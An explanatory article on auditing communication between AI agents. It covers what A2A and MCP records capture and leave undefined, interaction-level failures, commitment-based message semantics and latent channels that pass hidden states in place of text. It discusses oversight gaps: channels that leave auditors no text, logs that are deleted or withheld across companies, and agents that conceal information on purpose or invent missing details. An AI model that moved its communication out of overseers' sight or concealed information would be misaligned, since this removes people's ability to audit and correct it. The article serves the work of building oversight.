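# Auditing communication between AI agents: ambiguity, hallucinated coordination and failures of interaction

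## How AI agents exchange messages, and what an audit must establish

Auditing communication between AI agents means examining the messages they send each other to find out what they communicated and what resulted. The agents run on large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Companies have begun to split jobs among several agents, so that one searches, another writes code and another checks the result. Each agent then depends on messages for nearly all its information about the parts of the job it did not do. These exchanges go wrong by accident in ways that are hard to spot afterwards, even when every message has been saved. Agents can also conceal information on purpose, which is a separate problem. Communication between agents is growing, and Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) suggests that interaction between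 agents could plausibly come to exceed interaction that involves people, though this is a forecast by a company that sells agents.

### Agents and the ways to arrange them

A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. It becomes an agent when software runs it in a loop, with instructions, some form of memory, and tools such as a web search or a database, so that its output can make something happen. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, call the surrounding software the scaffolding. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write the loop as three short equations, which for a single agent come to this:

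$$\alpha_t = \pi(h_t), \qquad o_t = E(\alpha_t), \qquad h_{t+1} = h_t \oplus (\alpha_t, o_t)$$

At step *t* the agent has a history $h_t$, which begins with the task description. The decision rule $\pi$, in practice the language model, uses that history to choose an action $\alpha_t$, such as a search. The environment $E$ returns an observation $o_t$, and the software appends the action and the observation to the history (denoted $\oplus$) before the next step. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and when the history outgrows the window, the software has to cut something. A message from another agent is one more item in this history, alongside search results and error reports, and the software can cut it too.

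A multi-agent system is a set of agents that work on a task and affect each other through messages or shared files. Systems differ in which agents may write to each other. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) recommends starting with an arrangement in which one agent, the orchestrator, splits up the task, hands the parts to worker agents and merges their results. The research system that Anthropic described in 2025 works this way, with a lead agent and specialised workers that run in parallel. The workers report only to the orchestrator. If the worker checking a program for security holes finds a flaw in the login system that matters to the worker assessing the program's overall design, the orchestrator has to recognise the connection and pass the finding on. Anthropic warns that critical details often disappear in the summaries after several such handoffs.

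In a pipeline, one agent's output becomes the next agent's input. A company might have one agent sort security alerts by type and severity, others investigate them, and a last one choose the response. If the sorting agent drops or misfiles an alert, the pipeline keeps running, but no agent acts on the alert. In a debate, each agent gives an answer, reads the others' answers and revises its own, for a number of rounds. With a shared message board, agents read from a common store and write their findings back to it, so they don't need a coordinator or have to address each other directly. However, two agents may investigate the same lead, or answer each other's posts in a loop until the budget runs out.

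Coordination between agents produces a lot of traffic. Kim and colleagues compared groups of agents with single agents on the same kinds of task, using models up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They put the coordination overhead at 263 percent for debate, 285 percent for an orchestrator with workers, and 515 percent when the workers could also write to each other.

### The path of one message

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an experimental mode in which several copies work as a team and message each other. Anthropic's public documentation describes this mode in enough detail to trace a message from sender to recipient.

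Suppose the lead agent wants a teammate to test a login form. The lead's context holds its whole conversation with the user. The teammate starts with the general project files and the instruction the lead wrote when creating it, but not that conversation. So if the user mentioned earlier that the form must also work on old phones, the teammate will have that requirement only if the lead writes it down.

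The lead's model then produces the message in tokens, the words and fragments of words into which a model divides text. For each token, every layer of the network computes a hidden state, a long list of numbers that represents the token in the context of the text before it. From the hidden state at the last position, the model calculates how likely each possible next token is. The software picks one, appends it and repeats the process. It also stores the keys and values of earlier tokens, the numbers through which the model attends to text it has already processed, in a KV cache so that it need not recompute them. Normally the sender transmits only the text, not the hidden states or the cache. Kim and colleagues describe the result as lossy because the sender has to compress a large context into a few sentences. Some experimental systems send the hidden states or the cache itself over what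 researchers call latent channels, which leaves an auditor no text to read.

Claude Code delivers a message by writing it into a file that serves as the recipient's mailbox. It reports the message as sent once the write succeeds, so a message recorded as "sent" may not have been processed by the recipient yet. If an entry in the mailbox does not match the expected format, the software removes it and reports an error. Other systems deliver messages through a common protocol. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) singles out two: A2A, which Google proposed for traffic between agents, and MCP, which Anthropic proposed for connecting agents to tools and data.

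The software inserts the text into the teammate's context, with a notice that it comes from another Claude session and not from the user. The teammate's model then computes its own hidden states for the message, which also depend on the earlier text in its context. Even if two agents run on the same model and receive the same sentence, their hidden states for it will differ because different text came before it. The teammate may then run a test, send a question back, or continue working as though no message had arrived.

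A trace is the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and outputs in one run of a system. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) surveys systems that also record which agent delegated each task to which other agent, and the context in which each action ran. Traces can be too long for a person to read through. A team of agents at Anthropic wrote a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a little under two weeks and generated about six billion tokens in the process.

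### Four questions

Length is the lesser difficulty. To judge whether an exchange worked, an auditor has to answer four questions:

1. What did the sender send?
2. What did each side take it to mean?
3. Were its claims grounded? That is, can the auditor trace them to something that the agent observed or that someone told it?
4. Did the message change what the receiver did?

A log of the exchange answers only the question of what the sender sent.

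A log does not directly record what a message was intended to mean or how the receiving agent interpreted it. Reid and colleagues give the example of one agent telling another to "set the counter". The receiver may pick a different counter or value from the one intended, and where a person would probably ask, a language model may make up the missing detail. Saying that an agent "interpreted" a message is shorthand. Reid and colleagues give a similar warning about words like "plan" and "reason", which describe outputs that would count as planning or reasoning in a person and do not imply a human-like process underneath. The shorthand does little harm in an audit, because the evidence for how an agent interpreted a message is what it wrote or did after receiving it.

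An auditor can't tell whether a message is grounded from an exact copy of the message alone, because groundedness depends on how the message relates to the world. *PCM* (2026) gives the example of an agent that asks another to refund $120 on an order. A digital signature proves who sent the request, but not that the events that would justify a refund took place, and the sender's account of those events is what is in doubt. Adding the sender's tool results to the log helps less if the sender's own process reported them, because the auditor is still relying on the sender's word.

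Even an entry that looks like a joint decision may not record one. When a teammate in a Claude Code team finishes a plan in planning mode, it sends the lead a request for approval. According to Anthropic's documentation, the software approves the plan as soon as the request arrives, without the lead reviewing it. A later reader who does not know this could easily mistake the exchange for a review.

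A log can show that the receiver acted after a message arrived, but not that the message caused the action. To establish influence, an auditor needs to compare what the receiver did with what it would have done if the message had been absent or different. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) does this for latent channels by comparing the receiver's output with the message, without it, and with a message from a different example. Removing the message tests whether its presence matters, and swapping it tests whether it matters which message the receiver gets. The same method applies to text, provided that nothing else passing between the agents changes at the same time.

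An invented exchange shows how much the four answers can differ. A shop's buyer agent asks a supplier's agent to "hold twenty units until Friday" and receives the reply "Noted". The log contains both messages, with times and names, so nobody will dispute what the agents sent.

The messages are ambiguous. "Hold" could mean reserve the stock, keep the price, or delay a shipment. "Until Friday" may or may not include Friday. "Noted" may mean that the supplier agent has agreed, or only that it has received the request. Suppose the buyer agent then writes "twenty units reserved" into its plan, while the supplier agent only adds a comment to the customer's file. An auditor could tell from these later entries, but not from the messages alone, that the two agents understood the request differently.

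To check the grounding, the auditor has to look outside the conversation, in the supplier's stock system. "Noted" is such a weak claim that the comment in the file is enough to make it true. "Twenty units reserved" is a stronger claim, and the stock system contains no reservation to support it. The buyer agent's only support for it is the one-word reply.

Suppose instead that the auditor does find a reservation. The request may still have had no influence, because the supplier may set stock aside for regular customers every week. To find out, the auditor can rerun the supplier agent from the same starting point without the request and see whether the reservation still appears. Similarly, if the buyer agent stopped looking for other suppliers after the reply "Noted", the auditor can rerun it without that reply and see whether it keeps looking. Because a language model can respond differently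 to identical input, the auditor would have to repeat each test several times, both with and without the message.

### Failures that belong to the exchange

If another customer takes the last units on Thursday, neither agent is clearly at fault. The supplier agent noted the request, as it said, and the buyer agent read a common business reply in a common way. This is an interaction-level failure, which arises from the exchange between agents and is not visible in any one agent alone.

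A failure of interaction differs from a single agent's error that spreads. Reid and colleagues invent a scenario for each. In the scenario of a spreading error, a manufacturing company's forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K units". The purchasing agent then orders material for 105,000 units, the planning agent rearranges the factory, and the logistics agent books a fleet of trucks. The error spreads through messages between departments, but it can be traced to one agent and one step, and testing that agent on similar charts might have exposed the weakness beforehand.

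The other scenario takes place during a power cut. An agent that manages the grid sends the message "Substation 7 is now stable" to an agent that writes public announcements. The message is correct in the engineering sense, because the substation is no longer about to fail, although it cannot yet carry a full load. But in public relations "stable" means fixed, so the second agent announces that power is back and that residents may use it normally. Thousands of appliances come on at once, and the substation goes down again.

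This failure arguably did originate in an error, although Reid and colleagues say it did not. Nobody had told the communications agent that power was back, so its announcement contained an ungrounded claim that a stricter instruction might have prevented. Still, testing either agent on its own kind of work would probably have found nothing wrong.

In another of their scenarios, a retailer's forecasting agent predicts a 300 percent surge in demand for retro game consoles and sends the forecast to an inventory agent and a pricing agent. The inventory agent places large orders, assuming prices will stay the same. The pricing agent raises prices by 250 percent, and customers stop buying just as the consoles arrive. Both agents read the forecast correctly, but neither sent the other a message.

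Interactions among controllers have caused accidents in other engineered systems even when every component worked as designed. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites work on such accidents and concludes that checking each component cannot replace checking the system as a whole.

It is harder to say what share of real failures are of this kind. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, classified 3,211 failed runs in which agents had discussed a problem over several rounds, on subjects from medicine to coding and finance. Most failures arose in correcting mistakes and reaching a joint decision, rather than from isolated mistakes in the first round, and many emerged only after the agents had first seen each other's answers. Because every run in the collection failed, the counts show how failures divide up but not how often agents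 fail. Some of these failures presumably began with one agent's wrong answer that the others did not correct, so they do not meet the strict definition. The MAST failure taxonomy also has a separate category for misalignment between agents. For an auditor, the practical consequence is that the unit of inspection becomes the message between two agents, as *AgentAsk* (2025) proposed in treating each such message as a place where the work may fail.

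## What A2A and MCP record, and what they leave undefined

An auditor who inspects messages one at a time depends on what the message format records. *A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent Coordination* (Predoaia, Vu and colleagues, 2026) reports that A2A and MCP have gained the most traction among developers, based on GitHub activity and reported adoption. The two protocols complement each other. IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* gives the example of a shop whose inventory agent reads stock levels from a database over MCP. When a product runs low, the shop's order agent contacts the suppliers' agents over A2A.

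### How A2A works

Google published A2A in April 2025. Ghumare (2026) reports in *A2A v1.0* that version 1.0 was frozen on 12 March 2026 and that the project joined MCP at the Agentic AI Foundation in August.

A2A is designed for agents that different companies may have built with different software. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* treats each agent as opaque, so agents work together without access to one another's memory, tools or plans. In the invented exchange about twenty units, the buyer agent would not see the supplier agent's instructions or the comment the supplier agent wrote in the customer's file.

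An exchange usually begins with the Agent Card, a file that the supplier publishes at a fixed web address. It lists the agent's name, version and skills, the addresses where it accepts requests, and how to log in. The supplier writes the card, and Ghumare compares the sample requests in it to product copy. A cryptographic signature is optional and would not show that the agent has the skills listed.

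The buyer's software then sends a message with one or more parts, each holding text, a file, a link to a file, or structured data. The supplier's server can reply with a message. For longer work, it creates a task with an identifier, and the buyer can follow the task through its states. "Submitted" means the server has acknowledged the task, and "working" means the agent is processing it. The task pauses in "input required" when the agent needs more information and in "auth required" when it needs credentials. It ends as "completed", "failed", "canceled" or "rejected". A ninth value covers an unknown state. The server returns the task's results, such as a document or a price list, as artifacts, and the specification advises against putting results in messages.

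### How MCP works

MCP involves a host, a client and a server (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The host is the application that runs the language model and opens connections. Inside the host, a client handles the connection to a server, which offers tools, data and reusable prompts.

Suppose the supplier's stock system has an MCP server with a tool called "reserve_stock". The client requests the server's list of tools and their input formats. The language model picks "reserve_stock" and fills in a product number, a quantity and an end date. The client sends these to the server, the server makes the reservation, and the host adds the result to the model's context. An auditor who found this call would no longer have to guess what "hold" meant to the supplier agent, because the tool reserves stock and doesn't affect the price.

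The server can also refuse a call that lacks an end date. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a check covers only the form of the input. In its example, a tool is named "book_flight", but nothing in MCP ensures that the calling agent and the tool's developers agree on what a booking includes.

The current version of MCP dates from 28 July 2026, and some of its changes affect what gets logged. According to the list of changes (Model Context Protocol, 2026), this version removes sessions, which used to link the requests between one client and one server. Each request now carries its own protocol version and the client's capabilities. The client "should" also identify itself, but in a specification "should" marks a recommendation that developers may have reasons to ignore. The maintainers have begun to retire MCP's own logging feature and point users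 to general logging tools. If a connection breaks before the result arrives, the client must resend the request under a new number. An auditor may therefore find two requests to reserve twenty units where the agent meant only one, and the request numbers alone won't show that the second was a retry.

### The buyer's request, field by field

In version 1.0 of A2A, the buyer agent's request could look like this:

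```json
{
  "messageId": "m-17",
  "role": "ROLE_USER",
  "parts": [{ "text": "Hold twenty units until Friday." }]
}
```

Suppose the supplier's server creates a task for it. The supplier agent adds its comment to the customer's file and ends the task, and the buyer receives this:

```json
{
  "id": "t-88",
  "contextId": "c-31",
  "status": {
    "state": "TASK_STATE_COMPLETED",
    "timestamp": "2026-10-05T09:14:00Z",
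    "message": {
      "messageId": "m-18",
      "contextId": "c-31",
      "taskId": "t-88",
      "role": "ROLE_AGENT",
      "parts": [{ "text": "Noted." }]
    }
  }
}
```

| Field | What an auditor can check | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| `messageId` | Whether entries in two logs refer to the same message | Whether the receiving agent acted on it |
| `role` | Whether the client or the server sent the message | Which company or agent that was |
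| `id`, `taskId`, `contextId` | Which task and conversation the reply belongs to | Whether both agents still have that conversation in their context |
| `timestamp` | When the supplier's server recorded the status, by its own clock | When each side sent its message |
| `state` | Which state the supplier's server reported | What the supplier agent did |
| `text` | The exact words | What they mean, what evidence supports them, and whether they are a promise |

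An auditor has to rely partly on records outside the message even to establish who sent it and when. The role field shows only which end of the connection sent the message, so the auditor has to check the supplier's login records to learn which company made the request. Messages have no time field, and the one in a task's status is optional.

Everything else is in the text fields, which here contain a five-word message and a one-word reply. The buyer agent could have sent structured data instead, with separate entries for the quantity and the deadline. A2A would carry that data, but the two companies would have to agree between themselves on what each entry meant.

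The text may also be hard to recover later. The A2A Protocol specification lets the agent that runs a task decide which messages to keep in the task's history. It also says that clients must not rely on messages to deliver critical information. Google Cloud's *Package a2a.v1*, a reference for programmers, includes a method for sending messages but none for listing or fetching them afterwards. If the supplier's server had replied "Noted" without creating a task, the buyer would have nothing to look up on that server.

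### What "completed" certifies

The specification defines a completed task as one that has "finished successfully" but does not define success. The supplier's own software sets the state. Ghumare reproduces a short sample program in which the agent runs, the program stores whatever the agent returned as an artifact, and the next instruction marks the task as completed with the text "Done!", without any check of the result. A commercial system may well include such a check, but the buyer would see "completed" either way.

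In the example, the supplier agent understood its job as making a note, and it did so. The state "completed" is accurate for the note, but the buyer agent could easily take it as confirmation of a reservation. If the task had produced an artifact with a reservation number, an auditor could look for that number in the stock system, but a task can reach "completed" without any artifact.

A2A has no task state for recording a promise, although it has one for refusing a task. The supplier's promise to hold the units until Friday outlasts a task that ends on Monday morning. According to the A2A Protocol's *Life of a Task*, a task that has ended cannot restart, so a later correction has to begin a new interaction. If the supplier sells the units on Thursday, Monday's task will still be marked "completed". A2A supports long-running tasks, so the supplier could leave the task in "working" until Friday,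 but the protocol does not require it to.

### Eighteen protocols compared

Other protocols share these gaps. Yuan and colleagues compared 18 protocols using criteria taken from human conversation, grouped into three layers. The communication layer covers whether a message arrives, judged by transport, streaming and security. The syntactic layer covers whether the receiver can parse the message, judged by message format (the schema), task or session lifecycle, and error handling. The semantic layer covers whether both sides mean the same thing, judged by clarification (a way to ask what an unclear message means), context alignment (a way to keep a common background) and verification (a way to check a plan or result against the intended outcome).

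For each of the nine criteria they recorded full, partial or no support. They worked mainly from official specifications and published design goals, and they describe the scores as an interpretation, not a benchmark. The scores for six of the protocols were:

| Protocol | Transport | Streaming | Security | Schema | Lifecycle | Errors | Clarification | Context | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
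| MCP | full | full | partial | full | partial | full | none | none | none |
| A2A | full | full | full | full | full | full | full | full | partial |
| ACP (IBM) | full | full | full | full | full | partial | none | partial | none |
| ANP | full | partial | full | full | partial | partial | none | full | full |
| Agora | full | partial | full | full | partial | partial | full | full | full |
| PXP | full | none | partial | full | full | full | full | full | full |

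Of the 18 protocols, 13 fully support transport. Yuan and colleagues conclude that support for meaning is sparse and uneven, and they name A2A, Agora and PXP among the few exceptions. Where a protocol has no way to clarify or verify, developers write their own into prompts and connecting code. The rules for when an agent should ask a question therefore differ from company to company, and outside auditors usually can't read them.

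The conclusion is stronger for clarification and verification than for context alignment, where eight protocols have full support. A2A's full mark for clarification also looks too high. The supplier agent could have put the task into "input required" and asked whether the buyer wanted the stock or the price held. But A2A has no rule for when an agent should ask, and the survey notes elsewhere that A2A does not specify how agents should resolve an ambiguity. The survey may, however, rate MCP too low. The July 2026 version allows a limited form of clarification about the input to a tool. A server can answer a call by asking for missing information, and the client then repeats the call with the answer included.

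### Group decisions and the code around the protocol

A buyer and a supplier can settle their business in two messages. Groups of agents that have to reach a decision together need more from a protocol, and Kang and Diponegoro (2026), in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, examined whether five protocols provide it. They looked for six things:

- rules for joining and leaving the group
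- structured argument
- voting
- preservation of minority views
- referral of decisions to a human
- a log that reveals tampering and allows someone to reconstruct the decision

Each of the six criteria could earn two points, for a maximum of twelve. A2A and MCP scored one point each, and IBM's ACP scored two. None of the five protocols provided for voting, minority views or referral to a human.

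In one example, five agents must decide whether a planned computer system meets compliance requirements. A security agent wants to challenge another agent's claim because it has seen no evidence that the system encrypts stored data. A2A can carry the challenge as text, but it has no message type for challenges, so a program reading the log can't tell from the format that a challenge was made or whether anyone answered it.

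Most of the six requirements matter little to a buyer and a supplier, who have no need to vote, but the requirement for a log does. Kang and Diponegoro found nothing in A2A that meets it. They gave MCP partial credit, in part because its sessions kept track of the connection. They assessed the November 2025 version, however, and MCP has had no sessions since July 2026, so that credit is now harder to justify. They note that A2A's extension mechanism could accommodate all six requirements, but they found no proposed extension for any of them.

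Predoaia and colleagues show how much work a protocol can leave to the application. They built the same group of agents twice, once on MCP and once on A2A. One agent turned a written description into a domain model, a formal outline of the things in a field and how they relate. A second checked the outline's syntax with a parser, and a third used a language model to compare the outline with the description. If either check failed, a coordinating agent sent the errors back for another attempt, up to a fixed limit.

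The MCP version was simpler to build, but the researchers had to write their own code to keep track of conversations and task states. A2A provided both kinds of tracking but made the system substantially more complex. An auditor of an MCP system like this one would first have to learn how its developers chose to record progress. Under both protocols, the researchers had to add agents to check the result. The study covers one narrow pattern of cooperation, and the researchers present it as an experience report, so it can't show which protocol leads to fewer misunderstandings.

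### Messages that declare their purpose

Decades before A2A, researchers had tried to make the sender's purpose part of the message format. KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, dates from the early 1990s, and the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents followed with FIPA-ACL. In both, every message names the act it performs, such as "ask", "tell", "propose" or "accept". In simplified FIPA-ACL, the supplier agent might have replied:

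```
(agree
  :sender supplier-agent
  :receiver buyer-agent
  :in-reply-to m-17
  :content "reserve 20 units until Friday")
```

With this format, the supplier agent can't send a bare "Noted". It has to label its message as either agreeing or informing, and the log records that label. The content could still repeat the ambiguous word "hold".

Both languages defined these acts through the beliefs and intentions of the agents. As Predoaia and colleagues explain, an agent that sends a "tell" is trying to make the receiver believe something. Critics objected that an agent's internal state is hidden from everyone else, especially when another company built the agent. Nobody outside the supplier can establish whether its agent believed the stock was available, and therefore whether it used "tell" correctly. Language models make this harder, because it is unclear whether they have beliefs in the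 required sense.

The computer scientist Munindar Singh responded in the late 1990s by arguing that the meaning of such acts should be public. On this approach, an agent that sends "agree" takes on a commitment, whatever goes on inside it. Researchers in this tradition write a commitment with four terms:

$$C(\text{debtor}, \text{creditor}, \text{condition}, \text{result})$$

The debtor owes the result to the creditor once the condition holds. The buyer's request for a hold might come out as:

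$$C(\text{supplier}, \text{buyer}, \text{buyer orders by Friday}, \text{supplier delivers 20 units})$$

Agents can create a commitment, delegate it to someone else, or discharge it by fulfilling it. An auditor can follow each of these steps in the messages and delivery records without asking what either agent believed. If the supplier sells its last units on Thursday, it breaks its commitment only if the buyer orders on Friday and gets nothing. To write the commitment out, the parties must also decide whether the supplier may make that sale or must keep the units in stock until Friday, even if the buyer never orders.

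Even with commitments, the parties have to settle in advance which messages create one. A language model could produce "agree" as carelessly as it produced "Noted", but a careless "agree" would leave the supplier with an obligation that the buyer could cite.

KQML and FIPA-ACL saw little use outside research, which Yuan and colleagues attribute mostly to their reliance on ontologies, formal vocabularies of the concepts in a field and the relations between them. Experts had to write these by hand and keep them up to date. The systems coped badly with situations the experts had not foreseen and were hard to combine with ordinary web services. Language models can read plain sentences without an ontology, which removes much of the trouble. A2A and MCP also have no labels for acts like "agree", although the complaints were mainly about the ontologies, and a protocol could presumably have the labels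 without them. Kang and Diponegoro say that IBM's ACP had labels for proposing, accepting, rejecting and countering, but according to Ghumare, ACP merged into A2A in August 2025.

### When a task crosses company boundaries

If one company runs both agents, its staff can make up for a message format that records little by looking at everything else the agents did. If the agents belong to two companies, each company holds only part of the evidence. The buyer's company has its own agent's context and tool calls, the messages that agent sent, and the states and artifacts that came back. The supplier's company has the other agent's context, the comment in the customer's file and any call to the stock system. The buyer's auditor needs the supplier's records to find out whether "Noted" led to a reservation.

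This division follows from A2A's principle of opacity. The tRPC Group's *a2a interaction* explains that A2A does not define tool calls, code execution or reasoning steps. Some users of the group's agent framework wanted to see these steps for debugging or auditing, so the group built an add-on that sends them along with the messages.

A2A also has an official example of a traceability extension. Google's *A2A Extensions* describes a trace made up of steps, each recording a call to a tool or another agent. If the supplier agent calls a warehouse company's agent, the warehouse agent's trace can be nested inside the supplier's, so the buyer can see the whole chain. This works only if the warehouse agent also supports the extension. Kang and Diponegoro add that the extension does not make the log tamper-evident, so an auditor would still have to trust the supplier's account of what its agent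 did. Other extensions offer less. Aion's, for example, passes tracing information forward with a request but does not require the server to return any.

Each operator decides how long to keep finished tasks, so records can also disappear at different times. A server that no longer has a task answers "not found", and the specification recommends the same answer when the task exists but the client has no right to see it. This prevents outsiders from using the error to discover which tasks exist. However, a buyer's auditor who asks for task t-88 six months later and gets "not found" can't tell whether the supplier deleted the record or is withholding it.

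Even with complete logs from every company, an auditor may be unable to trace a request through a chain of agents, because each server creates its own identifiers. MuleSoft, which makes software for connecting business systems, says that in its agent networks an intermediary called a broker gives the client one pair of task and context IDs, receives a different pair from the next broker, and keeps the mapping between them. The client never sees the second pair. Suppose the supplier's server passes task t-88 to the warehouse company, whose server calls it w-203. Only the supplier can show that the two IDs belong to the same request. If it has deleted the mapping, an auditor with full logs from the buyer and the warehouse would have to match them by time and quantity. That match could be ambiguous, because several customers may have asked for twenty units that morning.

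## How agents pass hidden states instead of text

An auditor who has to match two companies' logs by time and quantity can at least read what the agents wrote. Some researchers want agents to communicate through latent channels instead of text. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey that runs to July 2026, compares eighteen works on such channels.

### The arguments for and against text

Communicating in text takes time because the sender produces one token after another and the receiver then has to process them all. Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, timed two small models on multiple-choice questions. When one model wrote advice for the other, an answer took 1.6 seconds on average, including the 1.3 seconds the sender took to write about 80 tokens. An answer took less than half a second when the sender passed on its KV cache instead.

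Writing also discards information, because the message contains only the tokens that the software picked and not the probabilities of the others. In *Let Models Speak Ciphers*, Pham, Liu and colleagues (2023) show the model LLaMA2-70B writing "9" in a calculation where the right digit was "6". An agent that reads the message cannot tell that "6" was also a candidate.

Text can also be ambiguous. In an example from Fu and colleagues, a coding agent tells a writing agent where to insert content. The instruction doesn't make clear that a marker separates paragraphs, so the writing agent puts the content in the wrong place.

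Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?*, combine these complaints into an argument against text as such. They describe writing as a function *f* that turns the sender's internal state $h_A$ into a message *l*, from which the receiver has to reconstruct the state:

$$l = f(h_A), \qquad \hat h_B \approx f^{-1}(l)$$

Many different hidden states produce the same words, so the receiver's reconstruction $\hat h_B$ will almost never equal the sender's state $h_A$. Zhou and colleagues argue that this error accumulates over many messages until the agents' actions diverge. They also attribute the divergence to training, because models learn to predict the next token, not to stay in a role or track a joint task.

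Different hidden states can produce the same text, but a difference between hidden states is a poor measure of misunderstanding. Two agents can have different hidden states for the same sentence and still agree that it means twenty units by Friday. A receiver that reproduced the sender's state exactly would also reproduce the sender's role. Passing hidden states between today's models would not solve the training problem either, so Zhou and colleagues call for new ways of building models.

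They concede that text helps people supervise agents. Liu calls readability the decisive advantage of text, because people need it for debugging and safety review, and recommends text wherever agents from different organisations must work together. He says a latent channel tends to be worth using when the agents are tightly coupled, the user doesn't need to see the message, the models are compatible and speed matters. A planning agent that feeds an executing agent inside one company's system might meet all of these conditions. The shop's buyer agent and the supplier's agent would not meet them all, because they belong to different companies and may run on unrelated models.

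### CIPHER: an average of possible words

The earliest of the designs, CIPHER, stays close to text. When a model reads a token, it first looks up the token's embedding, a fixed list of numbers. Pham and colleagues let the sender skip the choice of a token and send the average of all embeddings, weighted by probability:

$$\bar e_t = \sum_{i=1}^{V} p_t(i)\, e(i)$$

Here *V* is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, $p_t(i)$ is the probability of token *i* at step *t*, and $e(i)$ is its embedding.

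Suppose an agent is about to name a delivery day and its vocabulary has only three words, with embeddings of two numbers each:

| Word | Probability | Embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0.5 | (4, 0) |
| Friday | 0.4 | (0, 4) |
| Wednesday | 0.1 | (2, 2) |

In text, the agent would most likely write "Monday", and the receiver would learn nothing about Friday. CIPHER sends

$$0.5\,(4,0) + 0.4\,(0,4) + 0.1\,(2,2) = (2.2,\ 1.8)$$

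The sender's model takes this average as its next input and continues until the average is closer to the embedding of the end-of-text token than to that of any other token. The receiver gets the whole series of averages as input, along with the embeddings of the question. Neither model needs extra training, but both must use the same vocabulary. If their embeddings for that vocabulary differ, the sender computes the average with the receiver's embeddings.

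Pham and colleagues point out that people can still read such a message by looking up the word nearest to each average. In the example, the word nearest to (2.2, 1.8) is "Wednesday", the day the model rated least likely. The example exaggerates the risk of misreading, because real embeddings have thousands of dimensions and a word will rarely lie so directly between two others. Averaging also loses information. Complete certainty about Wednesday and an even split between Monday and Friday both give (2, 2). Such coincidences are possible with real embeddings too, because a real vocabulary has far more tokens than an embedding has numbers.

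In the experiments, two models debated a question over three rounds. Two copies of LLaMA2-70B got 85.0 percent of arithmetic problems right with CIPHER and 81.1 percent with text. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, they scored 66.0 percent with CIPHER and 64.8 percent with text. Across all models and tasks, the gains ranged from 0.5 to 5 points. The GSM8K test used 200 questions, so the 1.2-point gain amounts to two or three questions, and it is smaller than the variation of about 2.4 points in the text debate's own score. Better support for the idea comes from a test in which the sender used averages at some steps and ordinary tokens at the others. Using averages only where the model was uncertain worked about as well as using them throughout, and much better than using them only where it was confident.

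### LatentMAS and Cache-to-Cache: passing on the cache

Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, do away with words between agents altogether. In their system, LatentMAS, a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver all run on the same model, and only the solver writes text. A handoff goes like this:

1. The planner's model processes its instructions and the question and computes a hidden state *h* at the last layer.
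2. The software feeds *h* back in as the next input, where a token's embedding would normally go. Hidden states and embeddings follow different numerical patterns, so it first multiplies *h* by a conversion matrix, $W_a \approx W_{\text{out}}^{\dagger} W_{\text{in}}$. $W_{\text{in}}$ holds the embeddings, $W_{\text{out}}$ turns hidden states into scores for tokens, and the dagger marks an approximate inverse.
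3. The model repeats this for a set number of steps, up to 80 in the experiments. Zou and colleagues call the resulting states latent thoughts.
4. The software copies the planner's KV cache from every layer and places it in front of the critic's own cache at the same layers.

The critic's model can then attend to the planner's cache as if it had processed that material itself. The cache covers the planner's instructions, the question and the planner's latent thoughts. The critic therefore receives everything the planner had in its context, rather than only what the planner would have selected for a written message.

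Zou and colleagues tested LatentMAS on nine benchmarks in maths, science, medicine, common sense and programming, mainly with Qwen3 models of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The abstract's figure of up to 14.6 percent higher accuracy is the average gain over a single model working alone. The average gain over the same agents communicating in text was 2.8 percent in the four-agent chain and 4.6 percent when specialist agents reported to a summariser. The gain in speed was much clearer, with LatentMAS running about four times as fast as the agents using text.

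They also prove that the transfer is "lossless", meaning that a receiver with the sender's cache produces the same output as one that processed the sender's output directly. The proof rules out information loss during the transfer, but a receiver could still make little use of a perfect copy.

LatentMAS needs the same model at both ends. Fu and colleagues designed Cache-to-Cache for pairs of different models, which both read the same question. For each layer, a small trained network called a fuser computes a correction to the receiver's cache:

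$$C'_n = C_n + F_n\big(C_n,\, S_{g(n)}\big)$$

$C_n$ is the receiver's cache for the question at layer *n*, $S_{g(n)}$ is the sender's cache at the matching layer, and $F_n$ is the fuser. The software matches the two models' last layers first and works backwards. If the models split words into tokens differently, it looks up which sender token best covers each receiver token. A gate in each layer switches the correction on or off. Training changes only the fusers, but each new pair of models needs its own.

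This design adds the message to the numbers that the receiver has stored for the question, so the message takes up no positions of its own in the receiver's context. An auditor who wanted to see the message separately would have to save it before the addition.

Fu and colleagues paired a small receiver, Qwen3-0.6B, with three senders on four multiple-choice benchmarks. Depending on the sender, the receiver scored 3.1 to 5.4 points higher with hidden states than with written advice. Most of its improvement over working alone did not require a different model. The receiver averaged 37.0 percent alone, 46.4 percent with a copy of itself as the sender, and 48.0 percent with Qwen2.5-0.5B as the sender. Using a different model therefore added about 1.5 points, and the rest of the gain presumably came from the trained fusers and from extra processing of the question.

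### Interlat, StateBridge and ThoughtComm: hidden states as input

*Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Interlat, a system that sends the hidden states that accompany a written message. The sender writes a plan as usual, and the software saves the last-layer hidden state from just before each token. A small trained network, the adapter, converts these states, and the software then places them between two marker tokens in the receiver's input.

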